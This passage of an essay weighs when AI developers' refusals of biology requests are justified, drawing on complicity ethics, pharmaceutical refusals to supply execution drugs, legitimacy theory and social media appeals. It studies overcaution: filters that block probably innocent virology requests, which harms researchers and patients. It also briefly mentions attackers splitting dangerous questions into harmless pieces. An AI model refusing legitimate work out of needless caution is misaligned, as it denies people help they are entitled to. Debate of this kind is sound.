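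The other model's poorer advice may be a better protection. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations from the randomised trial in which AI had given beginners no significant overall advantage. They found that the models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, so the beginners were not held back only by a lack of practical skill. A trained virologist would notice many such mistakes, but a beginner would waste weeks on them, so a refusal that sends both to a weaker model hinders the beginner more.

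This is a point in the developers' favour, but it may not last. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If open-weight models are three to ten months behind closed models in biology too, the best of them now match closed models from the first nine months of 2026.

The rules can still delay the spread of a dangerous ability, even if they can't prevent it. UK AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of Mythos Preview to chosen defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models.

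The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Suppose that open-weight models acquire a new ability six months after closed ones. If defenders need six months to prepare, the delay covers all of that time. If they need two years, it covers only a quarter. Programmers can repair many software flaws within weeks, but vaccines take longer to develop, and making DNA screening compulsory has also taken longer. A short lead therefore protects people less in biology than in computer security, unless governments use it much better than they have so far.

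### Whether a gap of some months is enough

As open-weight models improve, a researcher refused by a closed developer has less to complain about, but the refusal also protects people less. The developer can't claim that the researcher loses nothing by using an open-weight model instead and also that refusing the same request keeps dangerous help out of reach.

The capability gap between closed and open-weight models lets a developer use the two defences for different requests. When a filter blocks something that only the newest closed models can do, it may prevent or delay real harm, and the researcher has a serious complaint because she can't get help elsewhere. If open-weight models already do the task well, she can easily switch to one, and the block does little except irritate her. The dilemma remains in both cases, but the gap shows where a strict rule is most worth defending. The boundary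 moves every few months, so a useful block may become nearly pointless within half a year.

Developers could regularly test their filters against the best open-weight models and unblock any question those models answer as well as their own. Under that policy, the two biologists would not have been refused. The obvious objection is that the most permissive company would then set everyone's rules, which is the curse again. Marshall and colleagues would prefer all developers to refuse the same narrow set of catastrophic questions, so that an attacker gains nothing by switching. Both policies could work together if developers refused that narrow set regardless of what competitors do, and used the comparison only for the much larger body of ordinary and dual-use biology.

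Verified access is another possible solution, since it could protect the public without leaving vetted scientists worse off. The dilemma would remain for people who can't pass the vetting, and the Nigerian scientist may well be one of them.

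## Refusal as a way to avoid complicity: weapons chemists, execution drugs and AI

When an open-weight model will answer an attacker's question anyway, a closed developer's refusal may protect nobody. The developer can still object to being the one who helps. That would give it a reason to refuse whether or not anyone is safer as a result, and perhaps a reason that needs no mandate. The argument has five steps:

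1. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a grave wrong that someone else commits.
2. By answering some requests, a developer would contribute to such a wrong.
3. The developer may therefore refuse those requests.
4. Someone who refuses to take part in an act makes no rule for anybody else.
5. Only people who make rules for others need a mandate, so the developer does not need one.

American doctors already act on similar reasoning. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, they should not take part in executions (Scribner, 2026, *Christa Pike's execution failed. Here's how lethal injection works*). A doctor who refuses does not change the law on capital punishment, and nobody would expect her to have a mandate for refusing.

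### George and the man who would replace him

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of such a choice in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife's job supports the family but puts them all under strain. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably push the research faster.

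A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought many people would doubt that answer. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams called negative responsibility. He objected that this view ignores the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". If George has to help make weapons he hates because of what another chemist would otherwise do, he has to treat his own convictions as one more item in the calculation. Williams described this as an attack on George's integrity.

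A closed developer is in much the same position as George when a permissive competitor will answer the question. If Williams is right, the developer is still permitted to refuse. A company doesn't have convictions in the way George does, but the people who build its models do, and some would presumably resign rather than help a poisoner.

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, was less sympathetic. In a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), he examined the excuse that it makes no difference whether I do something. He noted that a hired killer could use it too, since somebody will always take the job. He thought the excuse usually fails because refusing has consequences. A weapons chemist who uses it forgets that he could do useful research elsewhere, that his refusal might influence colleagues, and that he could then campaign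 against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

Glover also warned against ignoring small contributions. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the thefts leave everyone hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger. AI developers face the same problem when an attacker gets a little help from each of several models, although a developer, unlike the bandits, may not know what help the other models are giving.

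Glover admitted that a chemist with little influence and a large family might have no good consequentialist reason to refuse. His only remaining reason would be what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's declaration that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this but distrusted the principle, because others are likely to suffer when one person avoids complicity. An AI developer that refuses to help a vaccine researcher, for example, harms her and her future patients.

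### Two accounts of taking part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to explain why people can be guilty of something they could not have prevented. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes his view that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory develops military technology with Defense Department money. Kutz thinks she can't excuse herself by saying she only works in the lab.

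Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves comfortably. She would ask instead whether Miriam can coherently describe her job as harmless, given what the institution does.

Either version applies well to a developer's own staff, who could not excuse themselves by saying they only wrote the code. It applies less well to the relationship between a developer and its users, because an attacker who tricks Claude into helping has no common project with Anthropic.

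In *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They do not require the contributor and the wrongdoer to share a project. Their book of the same name (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) sets three minimum conditions: the contribution must not be involuntary or accidental, the contributor must know that the act contributes, and the contributor must know that the other person's act is wrong. Culpable ignorance can take the place of knowledge in the last two.

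Lepora and Goodin also treat complicity as a matter of degree. According to an online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they calculate blame by multiplying the contributor's responsibility by the badness of the wrong and the size of the contribution, then adding something if the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has no responsibility, so the teller's blame is zero however bad the robbery is. Lepora and Goodin also accept that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

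### The companies that would not supply executions

Drug makers have used the complicity argument against governments. About 89 per cent of the 1,683 executions in the United States since 1976 were by lethal injection, which depends on medicines that companies make for patients. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, then the only manufacturer of the sedative pentobarbital, announced controls to keep the drug out of prisons. The company said it "adamantly opposes the distressing misuse of our product", as quoted in The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015).

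By May 2016, more than 20 American and European companies had restricted the sale of their drugs for executions, citing "either moral or business reasons" (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). Pfizer then joined them, restricting seven drugs to buyers who agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections (BioSpace, *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*). All 25 companies with US approval to make potential execution drugs now opposed this use (Dyer, 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*). Pfizer was not known to have ever supplied drugs for an execution. It had acquired several of the seven drugs when it bought another company the year before (The Intercept, 2016, *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*).

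These companies had no authority over state governments, but together they made executions considerably harder. Ohio postponed all its executions until at least 2017 because it could not get the drugs, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Georgia, Missouri and Texas instead bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order under looser regulation, and some states promised their suppliers anonymity. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Virginia used a large wholesaler to obtain drugs made by Mylan, which had asked for assurances about their use.

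States also approved other execution methods. Tennessee passed a law in 2014 allowing the electric chair if it could not find the drugs. In 2015 Utah approved firing squads and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas for the same situation (Medical Xpress, 2016). In 2024 Alabama became the first place in the world to execute someone with nitrogen, a method UN experts likened to torture (Deccan Chronicle, *Lethal Injection, Nitrogen, Firing Squads*, 2026). In April 2026, while states were struggling to get drugs, the US Justice Department encouraged federal prisons to consider firing squads (Chammah, *Firing Squads Were History. Now They're Coming Back*, 2026).

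The refusals may have made some deaths worse. Blakinger (2026) reports in *Why Tennessee's Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere* that state laws now generally hide who carries out an execution and where the drugs come from, which makes it hard to check that the procedure works. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of Tennessee's drugs. Many things affect how an execution goes, including the prisoner's health and the team's competence, so it would be unfair to blame the drug makers for Pike's ordeal. Glover would still want them to consider such effects before refusing. Williams could answer that state officials chose the secrecy and the new methods and are responsible for them.

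The companies' case fits the five steps well. The buyer was a prison, and everyone knew it wanted the drugs for executions. The companies refused that one use and went on supplying medicines for patients. If Pfizer had stopped selling sedatives to every hospital because one might pass some to a prison, surgeons would have had a serious complaint, and Pfizer could hardly have justified the decision as a way to avoid complicity.

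### Plain purposes and small probabilities

Suppose someone tells Claude that he wants to poison his town's water supply and asks which chemical to use. If Anthropic let the model answer, it would knowingly contribute to the crime. The model may refuse him even if DeepSeek would help, because the refusal harms no legitimate interest of his. The complicity argument therefore justifies some refusals that the uplift argument cannot.

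The virologist is in a different position. In the earlier illustration for Fable 5, answering any one biology request carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping someone who means harm. George's case would be similar if the older chemist offered him a job teaching general chemistry, and one student in 100,000 would use the lessons to make a weapon. George could decline the job, but few people would think his integrity required it.

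The cases of George, the engineer and Miriam don't show how likely harm must be to justify a refusal, because all three have good reason to know what their work is for. Requiring near certainty would be too lenient, since someone asking for step-by-step help with a smallpox-like virus should probably be refused even if the chance that he is a murderer is small. But refusing whenever there is any chance of harm would be too strict, since it would stop libraries from lending chemistry books.

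A sliding scale is more plausible, and the factors in Lepora and Goodin's formula suggest how it might work. Suppose that an epidemic would kill a million people, that 1 asker in 100,000 wants to start one, and that detailed help with making a virus more transmissible raises that person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. On average, the developer would then contribute to one death for every 100 answers, which would be a strong reason to refuse despite the tiny probability. Explaining how influenza enters a cell adds practically nothing to anyone's chance of success, so the expected contribution is close to zero however many attackers ask. A developer that wants to avoid complicity should therefore consider what each answer would contribute rather than block a whole subject because it sounds dangerous.

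The hundred answers about transmissibility might also help scientists prepare for a pandemic and save more than one life. A developer that considers this has to weigh the possible victims of an attack against the possible beneficiaries of the research. It is then deciding how much risk some strangers should bear for the benefit of others. That goes beyond declining to take part in a wrong, and it raises the question of a mandate.

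### Where abstaining turns into policing

Developers also close accounts, monitor users and report some of them. One sign that such a measure is more than abstention is that it would still serve a purpose if the user were certain never to use the developer's model again.

Neither refusing a request nor closing the account would have a point then, so both can count as abstention. Closing an account is much broader, because the user also loses help with harmless work, as happened to the reseller's unrelated customers in the orthopoxvirus case. Pfizer's condition on resale also passes this test, because it controls what happens to Pfizer's own drugs.

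Monitoring is harder to classify. A developer can't avoid contributing to an attack if it never looks at what people ask, and deliberately not looking might be culpable ignorance in Lepora and Goodin's sense. Avoiding complicity therefore justifies screening requests, and probably keeping some records to catch anyone who splits a dangerous question into harmless pieces. Once the developer has stopped helping a user, though, it no longer justifies finding out who he works for.

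Reporting a user to the police or to other companies would still serve a purpose after he had left, because it is meant to stop him from getting help anywhere. George turns down the job, but he doesn't call other laboratories to keep his rival from being hired. Anthropic went further in the chikungunya case by sharing its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

Anthropic may well have been right to tell others about the chikungunya research. Anyone who learns of a planned massacre ought to warn somebody, and needs no mandate to do so. But that duty comes from the danger to the victims, not from the wish to avoid complicity, so it requires good evidence about the particular person. Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant the research for a weapon, so although it had a good reason to stop helping, its reason for telling others was weaker.

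### A supplier's own margin of caution

Defenders of the developers can reply that a supplier may decide for itself how careful to be. Pfizer did not have to prove to Texas that executions are wrong, even though just over half of Americans support them. If the law let outsiders overrule every doubtful refusal, a developer could be forced to give help that it sincerely believed might kill people. Nobody would demand that of George, so it would be strange to demand it of a company.

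The usual answer is that scale changes what a refusal does. If George is too scrupulous, one laboratory hires another chemist, but if Anthropic is too cautious, its filter blocks the same question from every unvetted virologist in every country it serves. Several other developers may be cautious in similar ways. The drug makers' refusals also had more effect as they accumulated. A state could get round the first ones by switching drugs, but once Pfizer refused, no approved manufacturer was left. Each company acted within its rights, but together their refusals had nearly the effect of a public rule.

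The defense that many permissible refusals can't add up to an impermissible one seems right when every refusal is aimed at the wrong itself, as with the seven drugs or the man who wants to poison a reservoir. It is less convincing for the requests in Anthropic's safety margin, which the company thinks are very likely innocent, because refusing a benign request avoids no complicity. The margin may still be worth having as protection against disguised attackers. But that depends on how many attackers it stops and how much it hinders everyone else, so the company can't simply cite its conscience when researchers ask for the evidence.

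## When a provider's refusal becomes governance

A developer's wish to avoid complicity doesn't justify blocking questions it believes to be innocent, but perhaps a company needs no justification. A printer can turn down a job because he dislikes the customer's poetry, and nobody asks who authorised him. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a virologist as freely depends on whether the refusal is more like declining a job or making a law.

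### The case for private choice

Freedom of contract protects people's independence as well as their profits. *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson, 2015), a pair of lectures mostly critical of corporate power, explains that Adam Smith admired market exchange because a customer has to offer the baker something he wants, and so neither begs for his bread nor commands him as a master would. A virologist with a right to an answer from Claude would be closer to a master, because she could make Anthropic's staff maintain a tool for work that some of them think is reckless. A law that compelled an answer would also go further than one that made a bookshop stock a textbook, because the company's product would have to write the text.

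Competition imposes on AI developers some of the discipline that elections impose on governments. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter after complaints from customers who could have switched to OpenAI or Google.

Being able to help someone also does not create a duty to do so. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Fable may be the best available help for developing a Lassa vaccine, but universities, funders and governments are responsible for vaccine research too. It would be arbitrary to assign the whole duty to whichever company has the best model.

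### What American law protects

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove, demote or label users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court majority compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper or a parade, whose editors or organisers may leave out messages they dislike. The First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, therefore covers a platform's choices in applying its content rules to that feed, even if the platform accepts nearly everything else. A state may not intervene merely to get a better balance of views.

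The ruling left much unsettled. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and its reasoning concerned feeds like Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, calls the majority opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online", while EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* emphasises how little it protects. In June 2026, five years after Florida passed its law, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) left the case headed for trial. The order confirmed that the First Amendment applies when people write the rules and algorithms do much of the sorting, but the judge thought that a platform devoted mainly to keeping users engaged might face much heavier regulation.

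None of these rulings was about a chatbot. According to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, at least five justices left out algorithms that arrange content without enforcing a platform's rules. If courts applied that distinction to AI, a refusal under a written policy might get more protection than an ordinary answer, because the refusal expresses the company's own rules.

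Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a difficulty for this argument in an opinion reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. If people decide what to exclude and an algorithm carries out their decision, the First Amendment protects the choice. If they tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and let it work out what that means, she was not sure that any human has made a choice. Fable's biology filter falls between the two cases, since Anthropic's staff wrote its rules but did not intend every block.

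Even a complete victory for the companies would settle only what an American government may force them to do. A company can have a legal right to make a rule and still be unable to justify it well to the people who live under it. The First Amendment also does not stop Nigeria or Taiwan from passing their own laws.

### Private government and the company town

Anderson thinks people overlook a great deal of power when they use "government" only for the state. By her definition, government exists wherever some people can give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of their lives. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to have their interests considered. Her main example is the American workplace, where the usual punishment is dismissal, which she compares to exile. Workers may leave, but most can only move to another firm run in the same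 way.

Much of this fits a developer. It writes general rules before anyone asks a question, monitors users to enforce them, and excludes people who break them. A single customer can't bargain over the terms. The rules are private in Anderson's sense even when the company publishes them, because the virologist has no part in making them.

But an employer can control how a worker spends her day, what she wears and sometimes what she does at home, whereas OpenAI controls only one of the virologist's tools. She can still do the experiment without the model's help, but her university could forbid it. Anderson treats private government as a matter of degree, and a developer exercises much less of it over a scientist than her employer does.

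Political scientists use the term private authority for rules that companies and other non-state bodies make across borders, such as accounting standards and labels for sustainable timber. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) notes that many international organisations gained acceptance because their tasks were narrow, like those of a government department. Their authority becomes harder to justify when their decisions affect other fields. Preventing biological weapons is a narrow task, but a filter that influences which virus a doctoral student studies has also begun to shape science policy.

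In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held a company to the same standard as a town council. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, which had houses, streets, sewers, shops and a policeman. A Jehovah's Witness handed out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission and refused to leave, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The majority reasoned that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his. It noted that the owners of private bridges, ferries and railways could not run them as freely as a farmer runs his farm.

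That principle seems to favor the virologist, since Anthropic has opened Claude to most of the world for its own advantage, but later decisions confined the principle to a handful of cases. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court listed running elections and company towns among the "very few" functions that make a private body count as the state. Supplying electricity is not one of them. Opening property to other people's speech doesn't make the owner count as the state either. If it did, a comedy club with an open-microphone night would have to admit everyone or close. A developer under the same obligation might well withdraw its model from virology.

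Electricity companies also fall somewhere between a shop and a town council. Courts don't treat them as the state, but legislatures can still require them to serve the public on published terms.

### Five signs of public power

Whether a developer's refusals amount to governance should depend on things that outsiders can check.

Market share is the most obvious sign that a provider's refusal has become governance, but the share that matters is the provider's share of serious work in a field, not of all chatbot users. If nearly all protein designers relied on one company's models, its filter would affect them greatly even if everyone else preferred a competitor. At least three companies offer frontier models, so no single developer controls all access to them.

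Laboratories' dependence on a provider can be measured by how much of their work stops when its service is unavailable. Fable's shutdown in June was a poor test because the model was only three days old and had answered hardly any biology questions. A survey of laboratories after the next long outage would be more informative. For now, the best guide to dependence is whether an open-weight model can do the same work.

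Researchers could test for coordination by comparing which legitimate requests each company refuses. The companies' refusals still differ, though the Frontier Model Forum's planned test sets of dual-use prompts could make them more alike.

The extent of state delegation varies by filter. Anthropic chose Fable's biology block itself, but the cybersecurity classifier it added during the June shutdown looks more like a government requirement. In *Halleck*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that a company can count as a state actor if the government compels its action or acts jointly with it. Refusals by the same model could therefore differ in legal and moral standing, depending on which filter produced them.

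Hazard rules also affect people who have never used the model, including those an engineered epidemic would infect and those waiting for a vaccine. The evidence is clearest on this point, but these effects don't by themselves make a rule governance. A drug company that drops a malaria project may affect millions of people without governing them. Effects on third parties give the public a reason to care about a rule, whoever makes it.

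These signs don't justify treating developers as governments over all of biology. A refusal comes closest to governing when no comparable model will do the work, several companies refuse it for shared reasons or at a state's request, and outsiders bear the consequences. Blocking a question about how influenza enters a cell hardly fits this description, but it better describes a filter that keeps every unvetted virologist out of frontier-level molecular design. Such a filter needs a stronger justification than a company's freedom to choose its customers.

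### Consent, expertise and public standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that an institution can be effective without being legitimate. A filter's success in stopping people therefore doesn't show that anyone had the right to stop them.

Suppose two virologists, one in Lagos and one in Taipei, have accepted a developer's terms. Buchanan and Keohane observe that someone who agrees to a club's rules has a reason to follow them even if she thinks one of them is silly. This reasoning works well for the promise not to make weapons, which both women would have made anyway, but poorly for the filter. Buchanan and Keohane think consent has to be substantially voluntary, and they doubt that a weak country freely joins the World Trade Organization when staying out would hurt it so much. The virologist in Taipei has a freer choice than that country only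 if another model can do her work.

They also doubt that agreeing to an institution in general means agreeing to everything its officials later decide. Anthropic can move the boundary of its filter without changing its terms, so neither virologist has agreed to its current position. A Lassa patient in Lagos has not agreed to either the terms or the filter.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority usually has a different basis. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second is more likely to do what she already has reason to do by following the first's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a hiker in fog who wants to get home alive does better by obeying the guide.

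Both virologists have strong reasons not to help start an epidemic. A developer may know which innocent-looking requests its testers have combined into something dangerous, so the virologists might do well to follow its rules on that subject. But the virologist in Lagos also has reasons to protect people from Lassa fever, and her knowledge is a much better guide than a classifier to which experiments would help. Raz accepted that authority can vary with the person and the subject. A developer might therefore have authority over a beginner but very little over her, yet the filter treats all unvetted users alike.

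Raz's argument applies best to the attacker, who has the same moral reasons as anyone else not to commit mass murder and would act on them better by obeying the filter. An honest scientist is more like an airline passenger, who has good reason to accept a search because someone else might be carrying a bomb, but that reason doesn't extend to being kept off the plane after the search finds nothing. Raz's argument therefore supports screening and fair vetting better than it supports a blanket refusal.

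Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions that states create, such as the World Trade Organization, so applying it to a company stretches it. They ask for the continuing consent of democratic states. They also expect an institution to avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own procedures and goals. Because outsiders often can't check whether it does these things, the institution must justify its policies in public and let critics challenge even the terms on which it is held accountable.

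Developers meet part of this standard. Refusing to discuss a virus does not violate anyone's most basic rights. A filter may be better than none, though Anthropic's August revision showed that a less burdensome one was possible within two months. Anthropic's secret limits on help for AI developers were a failure of integrity, which it promised to correct within about a day. The companies publish long safety reports, and outside groups such as SecureBio measure their refusals, the kind of scrutiny Buchanan and Keohane want.

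Consent and accountability are the weakest points. No developer needed Nigeria's or Taiwan's approval for its filter. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors. Anthropic similarly answers to its customers, investors and the US government, and a virologist in Lagos has little influence over any of them.

Buchanan and Keohane also compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer may reasonably assume something is wrong with it. Developers can reply that disclosure would also help people who want to misuse their models, which is true of the filter's exact rules but hardly of the number of toxicologists it blocks.

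### Giving a say to everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This explains what is wrong with consulting only customers, since a person who might die in an epidemic, or for lack of a vaccine, has more at stake than most subscribers.

The principle is hard to apply. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who decides. If possible effects count, nearly everyone on Earth should have a vote on a biology filter. A strict filter might, for example, lower each person's risk of dying in an engineered epidemic by one in ten million, saving 800 lives among eight billion people, but delay a vaccine that would have saved 1,000 people in West Africa. Almost everyone would gain slightly from the filter and might vote for it, although it would lead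 to 200 more deaths overall. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would help, but somebody would first have to measure the stakes, and much of the dispute is about what they are. The principle also needs a way to exclude the poisoner, whose interests the filter certainly affects.

No institution could hold such a vote anyway. Buchanan and Keohane think the world lacks the political structures and shared public debate that global democracy would need, and they don't require the participation of everyone affected, at least for now. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also denies that global democracy follows from the idea that people should have a say in what affects them. He argues that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens need a common legal order, one that greatly reduces national sovereignty, to treat one another justly.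 He may be right in general, but a contagious virus is about as strong a case of interdependence as there is.

The principle is more useful for identifying who has not been consulted. A developer that asks biosecurity experts to review its filter could also ask virologists and doctors from countries where Lassa fever is endemic, which would not require a worldwide vote.

### Rules for an emergency

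Developers can also appeal to necessity. If a new model could help someone start an epidemic and no public body has decided what the model may answer, the company has to set some rule itself. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this, accepting that an institution may fall short of their standard and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it has the means and the will to correct its faults.

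Necessity justifies less than developers might hope. Anthropic created much of the urgency by selling Fable in June instead of waiting for a better filter, and people who create an emergency have a weaker claim to special powers to deal with it. The virologist in Lagos could also fairly complain that a foreign company was obstructing vaccine research her own government had requested, even though that government had not told AI companies what to answer. The virologist in Taipei could make this complaint only if her government had requested similar work.

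Few people want the present arrangement to be permanent. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says no competing company should act as referee. Helen Toner wants a technically capable government agency and suggests assessing the strongest models inside each company about every three months, not just before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in early June for mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

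This suggests that a developer may impose an emergency rule without a mandate if the rule is temporary, narrow and publicly explained, and if the developer will accept a suitable public rule in its place. Fable's biology block only partly met these conditions, because Anthropic explained it at launch but made it very broad and set no end date. Amodei's proposal would let a government stop a model's release, but it doesn't settle who should decide which biology questions a released model answers.

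An expiry date would help, and it could apply only to the probably harmless requests that a company blocks as a safety margin. Every six months, the company would have to unblock them or publish new evidence for continuing to block them. Help with mass killing, such as explaining how to spread smallpox, could stay blocked indefinitely, because a pathogen does not become safer with time and a company needs no mandate to refuse such help.

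It is harder to know what a developer should do if the public rule is worse than its own, as the government's June order arguably was. A developer shouldn't have to obey every official who writes to it, so the public rule would also have to be narrow and explained. But if the developer alone decides whether the public rule is good enough, it can keep its own rule for as long as it likes. Someone who works for neither the developer nor the officials behind the public rule would have to decide that.

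## Reasons, appeals and outside review: what social media moderation offers

For most of their history, social media companies removed posts and closed accounts under rules they wrote themselves, often without explanation, much as AI developers refuse requests today. Campaigners, and later European legislators, pushed them to give reasons and hear appeals. Since 2020, Meta has let a body of outsiders overrule its moderators. A Belgian whose photograph Facebook deletes now has more ways to challenge the decision than a virologist whose question Claude Fable 5 blocks.

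### From house rules to users' rights

The legal scholar Kate Klonick wrote the best-known account of how this power developed. *The New Governors* (2018) describes how Facebook's first moderators worked from about a page of rules and relied largely on instinct. As the company grew and hired moderators in many countries, it wrote long, detailed and mostly secret rules to replace instinct, and trained moderators to apply them as lower courts apply law. Klonick thought the platforms moderated mainly to keep users from leaving, but were also influenced by American ideas about free speech. She called them governors because they decided what billions of people could say but were only indirectly accountable to them.

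In the same year, civil liberties groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles. Under these principles, a company should publish how many posts and accounts it removes, tell each user which rule they broke, and let them appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. Facebook, Google and Twitter endorsed the principles, but endorsement was voluntary and required little of them. Meta did not begin telling users which specific policy they had allegedly broken until 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

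The European Union's Digital Services Act made much of this compulsory from February 2024:

- A service's terms must explain in plain language what it restricts and how it decides, including any use of algorithms.
- A company that removes a post or suspends an account must send a statement of reasons with the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to object.
- Platforms must accept free complaints for at least six months and may not leave the decision entirely to software.
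- The user may also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform.

### How appeals have worked in Europe

Most corrections happen inside the companies. By February 2026 users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). People tend to appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably lower.

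The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. RTÉ (2025) reported that the centre is free for users and planned to fund itself by charging platforms for each case. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. Decisions took an average of 65 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

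The centre could examine the disputed content in only 28 per cent of its decisions. In the other 7,378, the platform did not hand over the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Account suspensions were the worst case, with more than 5,000 eligible disputes but fewer than 150 decisions based on content. The centre overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those decisions.

A default victory achieves little, because platforms may ignore it and often don't report what they did. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hateful posts that three campaign groups reported. It ruled against the platform in about two-thirds of them, but knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

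The most disputes came from France, and the most per person came from Belgium. The centre is open only to people in the EU, so someone in Brazil with the same complaint can't use it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, currently about 20 specialists from around the world, takes cases from any country and decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Meta has promised to follow these decisions. The Board also makes recommendations, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the Board, told Lawfare that he thinks of Meta's rules as like statutes and the Board's work as a little like judicial review. The Board first asks whether Meta followed its own rules, then whether the result is compatible with international human rights law.

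In 2024, people submitted 558,235 cases to Meta's Oversight Board, which issued 65 decisions, or one for roughly every 8,600 submissions (Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025)). An ordinary user therefore has almost no chance of a hearing. In 31 of the 65 decisions, Meta had reversed its original decision after the Board picked the case.

The Board defends this on the grounds that it chooses cases that affect many other people. In 2022 it found that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to an image bank, so Meta's software kept removing copies automatically. Meta has since set up a team to find such errors faster. After a case about breast cancer symptoms, Meta built a classifier that sent an extra 1,000 posts on the subject to human reviewers over 28 days instead of removing them. That is a small number for a company of Meta's size, but the people who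 wrote those posts did not have to win an appeal to get a human review.

Of the 2024 submissions, 33 per cent came from the United States and Canada and 25 per cent from Europe. Only 7 per cent came from Central and South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live, and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. A global membership was evidently not enough to make users everywhere equally likely to appeal.

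Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows 74 per cent of the Board's 317 recommendations, the Board reports. That measure is generous, since by the Board's count published evidence shows that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 of them, about a third.

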